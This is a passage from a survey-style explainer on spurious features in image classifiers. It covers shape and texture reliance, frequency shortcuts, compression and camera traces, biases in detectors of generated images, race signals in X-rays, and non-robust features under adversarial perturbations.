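Burgert and colleagues tried to measure reliance more directly, by weakening one cue in ordinary photographs and checking how much accuracy remained. They took 50 pictures from each of 16 ImageNet categories. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly leaves edges alone. To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second.

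The results are percentages of the accuracy on unaltered pictures, without the correction for guessing that the retained share includes:

| Classifier | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

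The ResNet-50 with basic training lost a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, and nearly three quarters when the images were cut into small pieces and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. They also find that modern training can reduce this dependence without changing the network's design, since it more than doubled the accuracy left after the 6-by-6 shuffle.

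Reliance also varied with the subject of the images. In five collections of aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture reduced accuracy substantially, perhaps because fields and residential areas look like textures from above. In most of the medical collections, removing colour caused the most notable drop in accuracy.

The treatments differ in strength, which weakens the comparison. By the study's measures, a bilateral filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape. A network could depend equally on texture and shape, and its performance could still drop far more under the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their treatments reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces.

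Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They needed one scale for the damage done by unrelated treatments, so they described every picture with a fixed set of measurements that involved no neural network and calculated how well these separated the 16 categories:

J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

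damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues then compared Gaussian blur, which weakens texture, with a distortion that bends the picture as if it were on a rubber sheet. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur, which they take as evidence that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

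This doesn't settle the matter either, because Jiang and colleagues changed the treatments as well as the scale. Gaussian blur softens outlines along with textures. Burgert and colleagues measured that it left only 66% of the shape, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. Bending a picture keeps its parts in the same arrangement, so a cat's ears stay on its head. The scale is also questionable, because a treatment may damage a set of hand-designed measurements by a different amount than it damages whatever a network needs. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the treatments and measurements they chose.

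The ranking of shape and texture therefore seems to depend on how one weakens each. An auditor probably only needs to know that the networks in both studies lose accuracy, often quite a lot, when texture is weakened. The next step is to find out which patterns the networks use for which classes.

### Searching for frequency shortcuts

The search by Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio for small sets of waves that are enough to recognise a class needs no words and no prior guess about the pattern. On ImageNet it works as follows:

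1. Divide the grid of waves into 16 large square patches and choose 60% of them at random. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 candidates.
2. For each candidate, filter a sample of training pictures so that only the chosen waves remain. Run the network on them and record its loss for each class, a number that is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability.
3. For each class, keep the candidates with the lowest loss.
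4. Divide these into smaller patches, choose 60% at random again, and repeat. Each round keeps 60% of what the previous one kept, so after six rounds about 5% of the waves remain (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

The final test uses new pictures of the class, filtered to keep only the frequencies selected by the search. If the network still labels more than a chosen percentage of them correctly, the class counts as having a frequency shortcut. A full search takes about nine days on one graphics card. An earlier method, which removed one frequency at a time, would have taken an estimated 354 days.

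The search found many weak shortcuts but few strong ones. With 5% of the waves, a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, recognised more than a tenth of the pictures in 343 of the 1,000 classes, and more than half in 22. Only "window screen", the class that did better filtered than whole, passed 90%. CCT, which combines a convolutional network with a transformer (a design that can relate distant parts of a picture directly), recognised more than half the pictures in 142 classes.

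The rates are much higher for networks that have only ten classes to choose from:

| Class | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Siamese cat | 98% | 94% |
| Ox | 90% | 76% |
| Airliner | 88% | 100% |
| Frog | 78% | 46% |
| Container ship | 76% | 82% |
| Zebra | 70% | 78% |
| Hummingbird | 52% | 30% |
| Truck | 50% | 8% |
| Golden retriever | 26% | 46% |
| Wagon | 0% | 6% |

Six of the ten classes reach 60% for ResNet-18, compared with 16 of the 1,000 classes in full ImageNet. A pattern that separates an ox from nine other classes may not separate it from hundreds of other animals. So a small experiment is a poor guide to how much shortcut learning occurs in a large one.

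The older method gave the ox only 2%. It scored each frequency separately, and many matter only in combination. An auditor who tested frequencies one by one could easily conclude that none was important.

These percentages count only pictures of the class itself, and the search optimises them directly. It could therefore find either waves that identify a window screen or a filter that makes almost any picture look like one. A picture reduced to a few waves may well resemble a mesh, whatever it originally showed.

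The ten-class ResNet-18 was tested on cartoons, paintings and sketches of objects similar to those in its classes, with "Siamese cat" counted as the correct label for a tabby. It classified 27% of the tabbies correctly without filtering and 89% after the Siamese cat filter was applied. For tree frogs, the frog filter raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio conclude that the shortcuts are present in the new pictures, but the filter itself may have created the pattern. Applying the Siamese cat filter to airliners and trucks and counting how often the network classified them as Siamese cats would help to distinguish these explanations.

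Their comparison of test sets gives better evidence that the patterns matter for whole pictures. The shortcut classes did worse than the others on cartoons, paintings and toys, better on photographs with added noise, blur or artificial weather, and about equally well on hand-drawn sketches. One would expect these results if the networks relied on texture, which survives most corruption of a photograph but not a change of medium.

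The comparison is still between different classes, and the shortcut classes were already ahead on ordinary photographs. They may be easier to recognise, which would explain their lead on corrupted pictures even if the shortcut had no effect. It wouldn't explain why the lead disappears on sketches and reverses on cartoons.

### Which patterns have words

Some of these patterns are easy to describe. A captioner might well call a zebra "striped", for example. The Describable Textures Dataset, which Cimpoi and colleagues released in 2014, sorts pictures under 47 such terms, including "striped", "meshed" and "wrinkled". "Meshed" describes a window screen well, and "wrinkled" fits both the hairless cat and the elephant. Adding all 47 to an auditor's keyword list would take very little effort.

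However, these words are coarse. Suppose a classifier misclassifies every picture with stripes of one particular spacing, which make up a fifth of the striped pictures, and has an error rate of 5% on the rest. Its error rate on striped pictures is then 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 5% = 24%, so "striped" would probably show up in the audit, but the spacing would not be identified. If an engineer responded by collecting more striped pictures of the same mix, four out of five would lack the spacing that causes the failures.

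People also seem to agree less about textures than about shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the class of pictures that showed only one cue, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures, compared with 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures on the older cue-conflict pictures. The textures that scored 0.80 were selected because people could recognise them, so agreement on arbitrary textures would presumably be lower. The participants named objects rather than describing patterns, but agreement is still relevant to an auditor that works from captions, because it depends on different people using similar words for the same thing.

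A frequency subset can be even harder to put into words. ImageNet pictures are usually 224 pixels wide and high, which gives 50,176 positions on the grid of waves, and the search returns a list of about 2,300 of them. The list defines the feature exactly, and a computer can quickly calculate the feature's value, but the feature is not captionable because nobody can look at a photograph and judge how strong those waves are.

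The list also can't serve as a name for the feature, because the repeated searches on airplanes returned different waves that produced similar stripes. The network presumably responds to something that all these subsets share.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio report that most of their shortcuts correspond to textures, based on how filtered pictures look and on the pattern of results across test sets. This might suggest that most of the shortcuts can be described in words, but they didn't count how many of the textures have a usable name. One could test this by asking people to describe the filtered pictures, then checking whether others can match the descriptions to the right class. The eight pictures from Wang, Wu and colleagues are a clearer example of a feature that can't be described in words, since the detail that determined the label was almost invisible.

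### Frequency shortcuts and adversarial attacks

Adversarial perturbations may exploit the same patterns that people can't describe. Wang, Wu and colleagues propose that if a network relies on high-frequency detail, someone can change its output by altering detail that nobody sees. They tested this by smoothing the filters in a network's first layer, which makes it less sensitive to high frequencies. Its accuracy under a strong attack rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. High frequencies may explain part of the network's vulnerability, but this crude fix left most of it in place.

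The frequency shortcuts found by the search evidently differ from non-robust features, which can lose or reverse their link with the label after a small change to the image. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio attacked four networks with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would do more harm to the network's prediction, then shifts every pixel in that direction, here by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. In all four networks, the classes with frequency shortcuts held up better than the others, especially those with strong shortcuts. The likely reason is that the attack barely alters textures, such as a zebra's stripes, which differ by far more than 4 brightness levels.

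The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the shortcut classes were also recognised more often before the attack, and the attack is a weak, single-step one. On CIFAR-10, Wang, Wu and colleagues found that a somewhat larger one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 10.7%, while a repeated attack of the same size cut it to 0.3%. A stronger attack might reduce accuracy on all the ImageNet classes to the same level.

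If the difference is real, adversarial training can't be expected to remove frequency shortcuts. Kim, Lee and colleagues have some evidence on this from 12 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. On the cue-conflict pictures, these networks appeared to shift strongly from texture towards shape. On the new pictures, which show each cue separately, their preference did not differ significantly from an ordinary network's.

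## Traces of compression, resizing, cameras and scanners

Some of the fine patterns in a photograph come from the scene, such as a zebra's stripes. The camera adds others, and so does any software that later saves, shrinks or sharpens the picture. Most of these added traces have exact names and simple causes, but people rarely notice them and captions leave them out.

### How the marks get into the pixels

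JPEG saves space by rounding numbers. The software cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. It then divides each weight by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Lower quality settings use larger steps. With a step of 10, a weight of 37 becomes 4, and a program that opens the file multiplies this by 10 to get 40. A weight of 3 becomes 0, so that pattern disappears from the block.

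Nobody can see the difference between a weight of 37 and one of 40. But every weight for this pattern is now a multiple of 10, which would be very unlikely in an untouched photograph. A program that collects the weights from thousands of blocks can easily detect the gaps between the multiples.

A second compression leaves a distinct pattern. Suppose someone saves the same picture again with a step of 6. The multiples of 10 move to the nearest multiples of 6, so 10 becomes 12, 20 becomes 18, 30 stays at 30 and 40 becomes 42. The weights 6, 24 and 36 are missing, though they would appear in a picture compressed only once with a step of 6. In practice, rounding the pixels between the two compressions blurs the pattern a little. Two pictures can therefore have the same final quality setting and still differ in a way that a program can detect.

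Resizing creates regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. If a row has the brightness values 10, 30 and 20, a simple program can lengthen it by inserting the average of each adjacent pair, which gives 10, 20, 30, 25, 20. Across the whole picture, every second pixel is then exactly the average of its neighbours. Other interpolation methods weight the pixels differently and leave different patterns.

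A common way to sharpen a picture is to exaggerate how it differs from a blurred copy:

sharpened = α × original + (1 − α) × blurred

With α = 2, a pixel with a brightness of 120 and a blurred value of 100 becomes 140. This gives edges a faint bright rim on one side and a dark one on the other. Cameras leave traces too, because they differ in their lenses, their sensors and the processing they apply before saving a file.

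### How a trace comes to predict a label

These marks become spurious features when the images of each class come from different sources. If one team collected pictures of cows from a website that compresses uploads heavily, and another team photographed the camels itself, a classifier can use the rounding gaps to separate the two animals quite well. If every class contains the same mixture of marks, they don't help a classifier predict the label.

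Researchers have built classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays using positive scans from one dataset and negative scans from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this "near worst-case confounding", since any difference between the two sources also separates positive scans from negative ones. They found that classifiers built this way owed most of their performance to shortcuts.

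### What encoders retain

A network could in principle ignore all these marks, as people do. Ramos and colleagues tested whether 47 visual encoders ignore them. Of these, 24 were image-text encoders such as CLIP, 11 were trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and 12 were self-supervised, meaning they learned from pictures without labels or text.

The researchers altered each training picture with a randomly chosen setting, ran it through an encoder, and trained a linear classifier to recover the setting from the encoder's output. A linear classifier just takes weighted sums, so it succeeds only if the output contains the information in an easily readable form.

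| Trace | Options | Accuracy of guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour detail | 17% |
| Sharpening | None, α = 2 or α = 4 | 33% |
| Resizing | Original, half or double size | 33% |
| Interpolation | Four methods | 25% |

On ImageNet, image-text encoders could exceed 80% accuracy for compression, sharpening and resizing. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, though the best encoders still did much better than guessing. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst. The compression settings were fairly mild, and the images had already been processed before the experiment, so the classifiers had to detect the newest processing on top of earlier traces. But multimodal models often fail when asked about a mild distortion, so an encoder can evidently pick up traces that a captioner would not report.

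Camera traces are harder to study because nobody can add them to a picture afterwards. Ramos and colleagues downloaded 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with the settings each camera had recorded in the file. The content of a photograph could hint at the camera settings, since people who photograph birds may favour particular lenses, so they masked the central 95% of each picture. The encoders could no longer recognise the subject from the thin frame that remained. They also made sure no photographer appeared in both the training and the test pictures.

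Random guessing among nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was above 20% with every image-text encoder and above 30% with some, but no self-supervised encoder passed 30%. These figures come from the corrected version of the study, which, unlike the version published at a conference, crops pictures to the same size for every encoder before masking them. Accuracy was higher with less masking, so content and camera seem to be correlated on Flickr. Even a thin unmasked frame may show that a picture is mostly sky, and a little of the remaining accuracy could come from such hints.

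### What a trace does to similarity

A classifier trained to find a trace will use any scrap of it, so these results don't show that traces affect anything else. To test that, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by looking up the training pictures that the encoder places closest to it. They compared five set-ups:

| Set-up | Training pictures of the right class | Training pictures of other classes |
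| --- | --- | --- |
| All same | Same trace as the test picture | Same trace |
| All different | Different trace | Different trace |
| Positives same | Same trace | Different trace |
| Negatives same | Different trace | Same trace |
| Uniform | Random trace | Random trace |

When trace and class varied together, as in "positives same" and "negatives same", accuracy changed considerably for some encoders. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no difference. Image-text encoders were the most sensitive. In the "all different" and "uniform" set-ups, accuracy was typically slightly below the "all same" baseline.

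A simple model explains this pattern. Suppose the similarity of two pictures is the match between their contents, plus a bonus of 0.05 if they have the same trace. On content alone, a test picture of a cow matches another cow picture at 0.70 and a camel picture at 0.66. If all three have the same trace, the scores rise to 0.75 and 0.71, and the cow still ranks first. It also ranks first if neither picture shares the test picture's trace, because neither gets the bonus. But if only the camel picture shares the trace, it scores 0.71 and ranks above the cow. The trace affects the ranking only when some candidates share the test picture's trace and others don't.

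Engineers usually test robustness by training on clean pictures and then degrading all the test pictures, which corresponds to "all different". That test would have made mild compression look almost harmless. The harmful set-ups are artificial, because Ramos and colleagues built a separate training set for each test picture. They describe these set-ups as extreme cases that could still arise for a particular picture in practice.

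They also tested camera traces in unedited photographs. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder had to match one photograph to its partner among a set of distractors. All the encoders did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the query, and one fell from almost perfect to below 85%. An encoder could thus rank a different object above the same object because the camera matched. However, photographs from a recent phone and a 2008 camera may well look different, so this trace is probably easier to describe than mild compression.

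Ramos and colleagues suspect that image-text encoders are so sensitive to processing traces because of how they are trained. Self-supervised training usually presents each picture with altered colours, blur and crops, and rewards the encoder for treating the versions alike. Image-text training mostly skips this. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder with random colour changes, greyscale and blur, processing traces became much harder to recover and had much less influence on classification. Camera traces weakened too, but less consistently. The explanation is incomplete, since SigLIP, another image-text encoder, retains less information about compression even though its training did not include heavy alterations.

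Bias-to-Text and several other language-based auditors use an image-text encoder to compare pictures with words, so a trace can distort their scores even if no caption mentions it. In the earlier compression example, 80% of the misclassified pictures are heavily compressed, compared with 10% of the correctly classified ones. Suppose heavy compression raises a picture's similarity to the word "room" by 0.02. The average similarity then rises by 0.016 for the misclassified pictures and by 0.002 for the correctly classified ones, so the keyword's score rises by 0.014, or 1.4 on the scale of the published scores. That is more than "man" scored for the hair classifier, and it would happen even if no picture showed a room. Ramos and colleagues measured similarity between pictures, not between pictures and words, so the real size of such shifts is unknown.

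### Detectors of generated images

Ramos and colleagues presume that the same sensitivity helps image-text encoders distinguish photographs from AI-generated pictures. Generators leave faint patterns in their images, so fine detail can help with detection, but a detector may instead pick up detail that comes from something else, such as compression.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, studied GenImage, a large dataset that combines ImageNet photographs with the output of eight image generators. The photographs are JPEG files, mostly saved at quality 96, and come in many sizes. The generated pictures are lossless PNG files, and each generator's pictures are all one size. The five other datasets that Grommelt and colleagues reviewed also contain photographs with JPEG compression and generated pictures without it.

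ResNet-50 detectors, each trained on pictures from one generator, did almost perfectly on new pictures from the same generator but poorly on most others. Grommelt and colleagues then compressed the test pictures. At quality 95, average accuracy across generators was 53.9%, close to chance, because the detectors mistook most generated pictures for photographs. This alone doesn't prove that the detectors had learned compression, since rounding may also have destroyed the patterns left by the generators.

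To rule that out, they took uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no generator patterns, and tested them on the detector trained with pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator. It classified 80.5% of them as real. After compression at quality 95, which hardly changes how a photograph looks, it classified 94.8% as real, removing about three quarters of the false alarms. At quality 60, it classified all of them as real. The result therefore depended on compression, which has nothing to do with whether a face is real. Compression may have added a mark that the detector associates with photographs, or erased fine detail that it associates with generated images.

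Size was a second shortcut. Each detector shrinks every picture to 224 pixels a side, which halves a typical ImageNet photograph of about 450 pixels but barely changes a generated picture of 256, so the resizing leaves different traces in the two. The detectors did worst on real photographs close in size to the generator's pictures. The one trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel pictures classified most photographs correctly except very small ones, and the one trained on Midjourney's 1,024-pixel pictures had trouble with large ones.

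Grommelt and colleagues next removed the compression difference. They kept only photographs saved at quality 96, compressed the generated pictures to the same quality, and retrained the detectors. The table gives the average accuracy on compressed test pictures, where guessing gives about 50%:

| Compression of test pictures | Original training data | Matched training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
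| Quality 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| Quality 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

Matching size as well meant keeping only photographs of roughly 450 to 550 pixels and generators that produce 512-pixel pictures, which cut the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. Average accuracy across all eight generators still rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer. The original detectors did worse even though their test pictures still contained both shortcuts. Accuracy fell slightly only on generators with the same picture size as the one used in training. For example, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, which suggests that size had inflated the earlier score.

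Removing the compression difference helped even on the ordinary test pictures, which is odd because the shortcut still works there for every generator. Grommelt and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Without the shortcut, a detector may have to learn more robust signs of generation. Alternatively, generators trained on JPEG files may imitate compression marks, each in a different way, and the original detectors may have learned to tell real marks from these imitations.

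A common precaution is to compress training pictures at random. Grommelt and colleagues argue that this reduces the bias without removing it. The photographs are compressed twice and the generated pictures only once, which leaves different gaps, as the example with steps of 10 and 6 showed.

Later studies controlled their test data more carefully. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for datasets in which the real pictures were compressed and datasets in which neither class was. Its detector performed well on both, while some leading competitors were less consistent. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests on a version of GenImage whose generated pictures have a similar JPEG quality to the real ones, and on a dataset that stores both classes without compression. It also uses test sets whose generated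 pictures were made from automatic descriptions of real photographs, so that both classes show similar things. This matches only what the descriptions mention, so compression has to be matched separately.

### Recorded race in medical images

With generated pictures, researchers could guess the trace because the file formats were an obvious clue. Medical images are a much harder case. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believe to be impossible. Their main concern is that a network trained to find disease could use the same signal and treat groups differently, and that no radiologist looking at the scans would notice.

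They measured success with the AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On chest X-rays, the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even on scans from hospitals that had contributed no training data. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

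Gichoya and colleagues then tried to explain the result with features that doctors can name. For most of these, they trained a model to predict race from the suspected feature alone:

| Information available to the model | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray | Above 0.95 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Average brightness of different tissues | 0.50 |
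| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, flattened | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Breast density and age (compared with 0.81 for mammograms) | 0.61 |

Models given only features such as body-mass index or diagnoses did far worse than models given the images. Flattening the brightest areas of the X-ray lowered the score only slightly, so the signal is not confined to those areas. Training a network on data in which diagnoses were equally common across groups lowered the score considerably, to 0.75. But balancing the data this way usually leaves fewer images to train on, so disease may not explain the drop.

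They also removed parts of the image. Networks trained and tested on low-pass X-rays predicted race well until the pictures were extremely blurred. Networks trained and tested on high-pass X-rays did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Coarse and fine detail therefore both contain a signal that predicts race, but the result doesn't show which a network uses on a normal scan.

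In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) give some evidence on that. They left the training X-rays unchanged and either blurred the test X-rays or added noise to them. The AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.72 with blur and between 0.74 and 0.80 with noise, so a network trained on normal scans depends on some detail that these changes destroy, or at least performs badly on unfamiliar images. They also divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square made almost no difference, with an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 each time. The middle square of the bottom row gave only 0.60 on its own, but a single square from the top row gave 0.87 or 0.88, so the signal is spread too widely for a heatmap to locate.

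Gichoya and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that scanner settings explain the result. The networks worked at other hospitals, they worked when all the training scans came from one hospital or one type of equipment, and in two of the datasets every patient had been imaged in the same places with the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

The argument from other hospitals is weaker than it looks. DeGrave and colleagues warn that the original and external data can contain the same shortcut, so success on external scans does not rule it out. If patients of different races tend to arrive through different departments across the country, a trace of the department would help predict race almost everywhere. The claim about identical processes is also doubtful for MIMIC-CXR, one of the two datasets. According to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray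 Foundation Models* (2026), 60.5% of its frontal X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals mostly use for patients too ill to be moved. The test with a single type of equipment is better evidence, but technicians can use different settings on the same machine.

Some later work points towards simpler signals. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, could identify race from counts of how many pixels had each level of grey, which discard every shape in the picture. Average tissue brightness had not been enough to identify race in the earlier study, but the full counts contain much more information than an average. Grey levels depend on the patient's body, the exposure and how the machine converts its measurements into a picture, so the signal could come from either the body or the imaging process.

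*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found a different result in ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately at several institutions, but they predicted race less well, and their ability to do so did not carry over reliably between institutions. The study concludes that the networks predicted race by recognising other characteristics that are more common in some groups. This is good evidence about ultrasound, but it can't settle the question for X-rays, where the scores were far higher and known characteristics explained little.

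A network can also learn the signal without being trained to predict race. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, replaced its final layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.86. The network's activations therefore contained information about race, as the encoders' outputs contained information about compression, but this does not show that its diagnoses depended on that information. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparity, and rely on earlier studies for evidence that such classifiers perform differently across racial groups.

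### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. They used the result to show how easily a network can make surprisingly accurate predictions that make no medical sense.

Such a prediction needs only a trace that differs between groups of patients. Suppose two clinics contribute equally to a dataset, and 60% of patients at the first drink beer, compared with 30% at the second. Answering "no" for everyone is right 55% of the time. A network that recognises the clinic from its scanner's marks can be right 65% of the time by answering "yes" for the first clinic and "no" for the second, without learning anything about beer or knees.

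An absurd label is therefore a useful check on a dataset. If a network can predict it, the pictures contain some signal that separates the patients by background, and a network trained on a serious label may use that signal too. An engineer can run the check without guessing what the signal is, but to remove the signal, they still have to find out whether it comes from the scanner, the clinic or the patients.

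### Testing a suspected trace

Once an engineer suspects a particular trace, testing it is fairly routine. They can measure how strongly it correlates with the label, change it in a set of pictures without changing their content, and count how many of the classifier's answers change. The compressed photographs of faces are a good example to follow. If the answers do change, the engineer can equalise the trace across classes and retrain. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing training scans in the same way as the scans the classifier will receive in use. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, also stress preparing X-rays carefully.

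The measurement has to use the pixels, not just the file format. In one of the datasets that Grommelt and colleagues reviewed, most of the photographs had been JPEG-compressed before being saved as PNG. The generated pictures are also PNG files, so comparing file formats would show no difference between the classes, even though those photographs still have the rounding gaps.

A compression trace is easy to describe, since "JPEG quality 96" is an exact setting that a program can apply to every picture. The hard part is thinking of the trace. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists chest drains among the known shortcuts for detecting a collapsed lung, and the identity of the scanner among those for hip fractures. A radiologist could suggest the drain after looking at a few scans, but would probably think of the scanner only after learning where the scans came from.

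Knowing where the data came from does not guarantee that researchers can identify the features a model uses. Gichoya and colleagues had expert radiologists, records of the patients' characteristics and scans from several hospitals. They tested body build, disease, bone density, age, sex, image quality, equipment and location as explanations, but still could not isolate the features that revealed race.

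## Non-robust features and the experiments that revealed them

Testing for a trace starts with a suspected cause, but researchers can also look for a signal without one. A computer can search for the smallest change to a picture that alters a classifier's answer, and that change may contain the signal. In 2019, researchers at MIT used such changes to build training sets in which almost nothing a person could see predicted the label. Networks trained on these sets could still recognise ordinary photographs.

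### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to change a classifier's output. The computation uses the network's loss L. For a picture x with label y, the attacker looks for

δ* = the change δ that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, with the size of δ at most ε

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step towards this goal. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, each time calculating which change would raise the loss fastest, moving a little in that direction, and shrinking the total change back to size ε if it has grown too large. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t, such as "dog", lowers L(x + δ, t) instead.

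The size of a perturbation can mean the largest change to any one number in the picture, or the perturbation's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each number by 0.5 / √3072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3 of 255 brightness levels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports that perturbations of length 0.25 cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 95.3% to 4.5%, and those of length 0.5 cut it to 0%.

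Adversarial training runs the attack during training. For each batch of pictures, the computer finds perturbations that raise the loss, then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures:

choose the network that minimises the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

Ilyas and colleagues used seven attack steps for each adjustment. The resulting network kept 82.5% accuracy at length 0.25 and 70.9% at length 0.5, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 90.8%. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training can improve accuracy on unaltered pictures when there are few training pictures, but reduces it when there are many. They suggest that adversarial training stops the network from using some fragile but informative signals.

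### What makes a feature non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define these signals for a problem with two classes, such as cows (y = +1) and camels (y = −1). A feature is a function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average over all pictures is 0 and its variance is 1. Writing E for the average over pictures, they distinguish three cases:

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ. It tends to be positive for cows and negative for camels.
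- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ. The link with the label survives even if an attacker picks the most damaging permitted change for every picture. Δ is the set of permitted changes.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but the second condition fails for every γ of zero or more. The worst permitted changes make the average negative, so the feature now points to the wrong class.

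Whether a feature is robust depends on Δ, the set of allowed changes to the input. People choose Δ, usually to include only changes they would hardly notice. Ordinary training does not depend on Δ and rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label.

The definition implies that if nobody can see a change that alters the feature, people will describe the picture the same way before and after it, so the caption cannot reveal the feature's value. A caption of an unaltered picture may still allow a good guess, since "a brown cow in a field" identifies the class and the feature usually goes with the class. That guess would contain no information about the feature beyond what the label provides.

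### A toy model with 10,000 weak signals

Tsipras and colleagues describe an artificial problem in which fragile features can predict the label better than a visible one. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a list of numbers. The first number, which represents something easy to see, such as horns, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are weak signals, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, each weak signal averages 0.03 when y is +1 and −0.03 when y is −1.

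A classifier that uses the sign of a single weak number is right 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak numbers divides the standard deviation by √10,000 = 100, which brings it down to 0.01. The mean is still 0.03y, so the average has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, and a classifier that uses its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

Now let an attacker shift every number by up to 0.06 in the direction of the wrong class. The mean of each weak number moves from 0.03y to −0.03y, which is exactly what it would be in the other class. The first number only moves from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94, and keeps its sign. The table applies the definitions above to each feature:

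| Feature | Accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | E[y · f(x)] | E[y · f(x)] after the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The visible number | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak number | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of the weak numbers | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The visible number is robustly useful. The average is slightly more useful on ordinary data, but a shift that is tiny compared with each number's natural variation completely reverses it.

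No classifier can avoid this trade-off in the toy model. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with error rate e on ordinary data has an accuracy of at most 19e under this attack. The factor of 19 comes from how often the two signals disagree. On ordinary data they disagree mostly when the visible number is wrong, in about 5% of examples, and following the weak numbers then gives the right answer. Under attack the weak numbers always imitate the wrong class, so they disagree with the visible number in about 95% of examples, 19 times as many, and following them gives the wrong answer. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary data can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

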